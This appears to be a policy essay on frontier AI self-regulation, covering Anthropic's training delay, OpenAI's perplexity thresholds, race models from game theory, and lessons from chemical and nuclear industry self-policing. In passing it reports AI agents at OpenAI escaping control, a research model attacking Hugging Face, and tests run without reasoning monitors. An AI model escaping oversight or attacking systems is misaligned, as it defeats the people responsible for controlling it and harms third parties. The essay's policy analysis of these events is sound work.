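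Amodei still opposes a complete halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do, so the blogger wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would not, the argument about China is secondary, and the disagreement is mainly about whether careful engineering can make the risk small enough. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe it could not, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him.

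### The delay at Anthropic

As a more immediate step, Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that the delay was not a response to any specific incident. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

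A six-week delay is a considerable share of a competitor's lead, but it is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. Even if the delay stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks, which it does not, a company moving at twice its former pace would still make in one year the progress that used to take about 1.8 years. The delay is more valuable as a precedent, because Anthropic says it acted before anything had gone wrong with the model, whereas OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed escapes by its agents.

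Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the delay. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote after the November report that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is uncertain because the threshold is a doubled pace and METR's range is 1.3 to 3. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis. But even above the threshold, Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on its competitors. Amodei himself says the American ones are close behind, and companies know little about each other's safeguards. The company therefore chose to delay and is free to reverse that choice.

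### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

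OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts the last word of two sentences, giving the actual word a probability of one half in the first and one eighth in the second. The geometric mean of these probabilities, the square root of their product, is one quarter, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. A model that gave both words a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it improves fairly smoothly as models get stronger and doesn't require exam questions, which could leak.

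Perplexity has serious limits for this purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had presented the idea on 22 November, conceded that it is hard to compare between companies. The result depends on which text they use and how their software divides it into pieces. He also accepted that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can help a model solve harder problems without predicting text any better. Language models already predict text better than people do, so a perplexity score alone does not show how far a model exceeds people at anything else. OpenAI has decided to publish its own scores over time, but they come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale.

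Both proposals tie further progress to proof of safeguards, but they differ mainly over who decides. Amodei wants a law and public testers. OpenAI wants common standards among developers and gives governments no specific part in setting them, though it says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Diario TI points out that OpenAI does not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to verify it or say what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the company's proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a great deal.

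OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Any lab would probably agree, but it would be hard to establish that one had broken the promise until someone defines loss of control and appoints a judge other than the developer.

### Capture, rivals and the share price

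Companies that ask for regulation invite accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Compulsory tests, audits and resident evaluators would cost Anthropic a small part of its budget but might keep a new competitor out of the market. Amodei's proposal counts against the simplest version of this accusation, because he rejects two things a company looking for protection would normally want: a single national rule that overrides stricter state laws, and some shelter from lawsuits for companies that comply. The accusation still has some force, because the leading developers know most about how to define a capability threshold and would strongly influence any law that used one.

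Under both the accord and OpenAI's proposal, the companies would agree on the standards they have to meet. A government satisfied with these voluntary standards has less reason to impose its own. An agreement among competitors to limit their products may also violate competition law, which is another reason for a legislature or regulator to set the limits.

It is also unclear whether slowing down does any good if others carry on. OpenAI complained that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei argues that a careful company can get others to follow, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those employers then become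 much more interested in those practices. OpenAI's decision to match the commitment on embedded evaluators is some evidence that this works. However, Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that this is a bad trade-off if even the leading company's standards are far too low.

The commercial motive is harder to assess. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares in the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay, and the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher. One day's price is not enough to establish why investors bought, but a sceptic could conclude that caution is good advertising, particularly for a company that sells itself to businesses as the careful choice. Against that, companies do not usually expect to gain from telling new shareholders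 that their next product will be late. A safeguard can be useful even if the motive is commercial, but a company that is cautious for profit will have less reason to be cautious when that would reduce its profits. In January Anthropic alone will decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training, and it could lose its place among the leaders if it delays longer.

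## Why stronger rules have not been adopted

When Anthropic delays a model on its own, it bears the whole loss, while any gain in safety also benefits its competitors and everyone else. A rule that applied to every company would spread the loss, and the heads of several leading companies now say they want one. Competition is the usual explanation for why the United States has no such rule. Other explanations include rivalry between countries, poor measurement of risk, the difficulty of checking on competitors, antitrust law, and honest disagreement about the danger.

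### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or quickly. A careful company lets outsiders test the model and waits if the safeguards are not ready. The points in this invented example cover everything the companies care about, including profit and their own share of the harm from any disaster.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
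|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A is fast | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 points by moving fast and 6 by being careful. If B moves fast, A gets 3 by moving fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by moving fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 3 points, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

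If both companies promise to be careful but neither can see what the other does, the points stay the same, so each company still gains 2 points by breaking its promise. Trust does not help, because a company that believes its competitor's promise expects to score 8 points by moving fast.

The result would change if an inspector always noticed haste and the penalty were 4 points. Moving fast would then earn A 4 points if B is careful and lose A 1 point if B is fast. Being careful would still earn A 6 points or 1 point, so it would be the better choice in both cases. Any certain penalty above 2 points would be enough. But if the inspector noticed haste only 40 per cent of the time, a company that moved fast would lose an average of 1.6 points to a 4-point penalty, which is less than the 2 points it gains from haste. The penalty itself can also be too small. If a point is worth $1 billion, California's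 maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of a point.

Real companies choose between caution and speed repeatedly, so one could punish another's haste by speeding up next time. That threat can keep both careful, but only if each can see what the other did and neither expects to win the race permanently.

Anthropic's conduct in Europe is consistent with the game. In February it made its duty to delay depend on what competitors do, yet it has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer may continue only if the risk is acceptable. Anthropic may have accepted the European rule because a regulator backs it and the company's main competitors also signed the Code. It may also expect the rule to constrain it little, since developers propose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

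Competition is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July, because the company already had software that read its models' reasoning, and using it on those tests would probably have taken very little time.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

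Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus e, where e measures how hostile the teams are to each other. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a competitor is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

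With five fully hostile teams and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 2/5, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the hostility raises the safety level to 4/5 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
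|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises when there are more teams and when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, so a fully hostile team that is 0.3 ahead of the next chooses a safety level of 0.3. Anthropic's current policy is similar in that one of its two remaining duties to delay applies only while the company has a clear lead.

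Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than haste, extra teams reduce the danger because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If the teams are not very hostile and skill matters little, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. It is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, than to have either kind of knowledge.

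This is a problem for the researchers who want developers to disclose test results, because a published score can show a company how close its competitors are. But the model deals only with what teams know about each other's capabilities. In the model, teams cannot inspect each other's precautions or enter a binding agreement, and an inspector could make a large difference in the two-company game. A disclosure rule could therefore make safeguards and incidents public while sending the most revealing capability scores only to a regulator.

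The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, that precautions always slow development and that no government intervenes. Several companies have so far shared the lead in AI, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### Rival states, weak tests and hidden conduct

Governments face the same choice as A and B, with no regulator above them. This explains the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons fairly well. American diplomats helped remove a reliability requirement from the draft, although the Pentagon requires its own weapons to be reliable. That would make sense if they expected other states to sign the text and ignore it. Rival governments can still agree on measures that slow neither side down, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House has taken steps towards setting one up with China, a move Amodei welcomed in November.

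Rivalry with China explains much less about why New York lawmakers removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor said the bill's obligations were not specific enough. The difficulty of measuring risk is a better explanation, because someone would have had to estimate a model's risk before calling it unreasonable, and even Google describes its own estimates of harm as highly uncertain.

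But poor measurement cannot explain why the Pentagon refuses to say how many autonomous weapons its reviewers have approved, since approvals are easy to count. Uncertainty also doesn't have to lead to weak rules. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that even experts disagree. He took this as a reason for caution and for public policy that rewards caution.

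A rule that binds competitors also needs someone who can check whether each one complies. Outsiders can see a release or a published framework, but not the tests a company skipped or the models it uses internally. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether its remaining duties to delay apply, and OpenAI complains that it cannot see other companies' standards.

An embedded evaluator with access to two companies could confirm to each that the other was keeping the rule, without revealing trade secrets. Musk has suggested that companies, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Competitors have the expertise, but they also have an interest in finding fault and learning secrets. Rubio-Licht expects Chinese cooperation to be hard to get.

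Even perfect verification would not be enough without penalties. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Anyone could check that it had not done so, but Mistral faced no consequences because the commitments carried no penalty.

### Antitrust law and honest disagreement

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint delay of new models might count as one. The law can also stop an industry body from punishing its own members, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission noted that oil companies might need an antitrust exemption to inspect each other, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*.

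Antitrust law may help explain why neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House accord lets signatories penalise one another. It also conflicts with the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, who wanted competing teams to merge or start joint projects. But it cannot explain why Anthropic removed its own promise to pause, because a company can delay its own product without anyone's agreement. Nor does antitrust law prevent Congress from ordering a delay.

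Some people who could impose stronger rules do not think the danger justifies them. Rubio-Licht writes that the Trump administration has made clear it does not believe AI poses the kind of risks the industry describes, and some researchers have long doubted the more extreme warnings. This skepticism explains the federal preference for voluntary arrangements better than antitrust law does.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but their companies have all since weakened their pledges to pause. Signing does not prove that they believed in the danger, but competition is a more likely reason for weakening the pledges than doubt about the danger. Competition and doubt also reinforce each other. The companies say they fear the danger but have not bound one another to a common rule, and the government that could bind them has doubted the danger and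 faced lobbying against strict laws.

### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, and researchers have had decades to measure the results. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

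The programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox note that a programme to save office paper could satisfy this requirement. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used public reports of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product.

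Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, but that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the study. The safer conclusion is therefore that membership brought no visible improvement, not that it did harm. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful from the trend alone. Checks of AI companies' voluntary commitments that lack a comparison group can mislead in the same way.

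In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between firms that join and firms that do not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found the opposite for safety at work. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69.3 per cent, though another method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If the same is true of AI, voluntary rules will do more to prevent the theft of a valuable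 model than to prevent harm to strangers.

From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify its members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The auditors certified management practices rather than compliance with a limit on pollution. The audits in the Illinois law and the White House accord have a similar weakness.

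### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The head of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Camacho that the institute's checks are "way more intrusive" than the commission's own. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes five-to-six-week inspections of every site every two years. Some inspectors work at other plants, so they know where to look for problems.

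Members have strong reasons to cooperate. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Insurers consult the institute's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The blogger Devanney thinks a plant outside the institute could hardly get insurance. He also points out that federal law in effect makes nuclear plants insure one another, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety.

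Camacho writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since 1979. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and there are no non-member utilities for comparison, so this record cannot be credited entirely to the institute. The evidence that the institute works is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI in the United States |
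|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 130 to 160 firms out of about 1,500 | Every utility with a nuclear plant | Six companies in the White House accord |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Very strong |
| Outside inspection | None required | Long visits by experts | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised them |
| Punishment | Expulsion, never used | Regulator can close a plant; insurers can refuse cover | None under the accord; small fines under state laws |
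| Shared cost of one member's accident | Reputation | Reputation and insurance | Mainly reputation |

Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, which makes it easier to inspect all of them. But they are much closer to the chemical firms in how they compete and how they are punished. They also have trade secrets to protect, which Oil & Gas Journal described as an obstacle to copying the nuclear model in oil drilling.

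Newcomers are a problem even for the nuclear institute. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined the institute's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one start-up told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join the institute itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). A new AI developer can reach the frontier much faster than a new company can build a reactor, so a voluntary body for AI would have less time to persuade it to join.

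### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In the July essay, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices brokers under federal supervision and is funded by them.

The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for cyber and biological dangers, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment on the American market. If necessary, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

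Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis' idea for an AI standards body. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day.

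In its voluntary phase, the body would have the main weaknesses of Responsible Care, because developers could choose not to join and would face no penalty for failing a test. By contrast, firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

The compulsory phase would be far stronger because each company would know that its rivals had to pass the same test, and none could gain by skipping it. Federal supervision would also ease the antitrust problem, since companies would no longer be arranging a slowdown among themselves. Moving to the compulsory phase would be difficult, however. Hassabis thinks it could happen quickly once the tests are shown to work, but he does not say who would decide whether they do. Opponents could cite the known weakness of current tests as a reason to wait.

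The proposal also deals mainly with the release of models. OpenAI's research model would not have needed a review before it attacked Hugging Face, because the company never planned to release it. The body would have to know what companies were training to coordinate a slowdown, and tests of finished models would not reveal that. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators and could fill part of this gap. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She also wants standards of measurement and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

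### Whether good practice spreads by itself

Amodei accepts that competition pushes companies to cut corners, but he thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract this, because recruits and sometimes customers reward a careful company. He calls these effects "very strong" but gives no figures. In the two-company game, a reward of more than 2 points for being careful would work as well as a penalty of more than 2 points for haste, as long as recruits and customers can tell which company is careful.

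The spread of safety frameworks gives him some support. OpenAI and Google published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's, before any joint deadline, but the Seoul deadline probably influenced later companies more than Anthropic's example did. Companies also fell far short of adopting each other's best text, which was free to read. On SaferAI's 2025 scoring, a company using the best existing text on every criterion would have scored about three times as high as the median company.

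Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. The pledge to pause spread from Anthropic to the sixteen companies that made it in Seoul, and then several of the leading ones weakened it.

Better evidence for voluntary practice comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management with independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites two studies in which facilities that adopted the standard improved their environmental performance. One of the studies found that the standard worked better for early adopters. This suggests that the first companies to take up a practice may be the most serious about it, and that later ones may get certified without changing their conduct as much.

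A similar study of AI companies could record when each one adopted each safeguard. If the safeguards that Anthropic had advertised to recruits spread faster than equally costly ones it had not advertised, that would support Amodei's account.

The chemical industry also shows that reputation can recover without better conduct. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that accidents at one firm did less harm to other firms after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Yet King and Lenox had found no sign that members were cutting toxic emissions faster than other firms. Recruits and customers who judge AI companies by their published promises could likewise reward companies whose conduct is no better than their competitors'.
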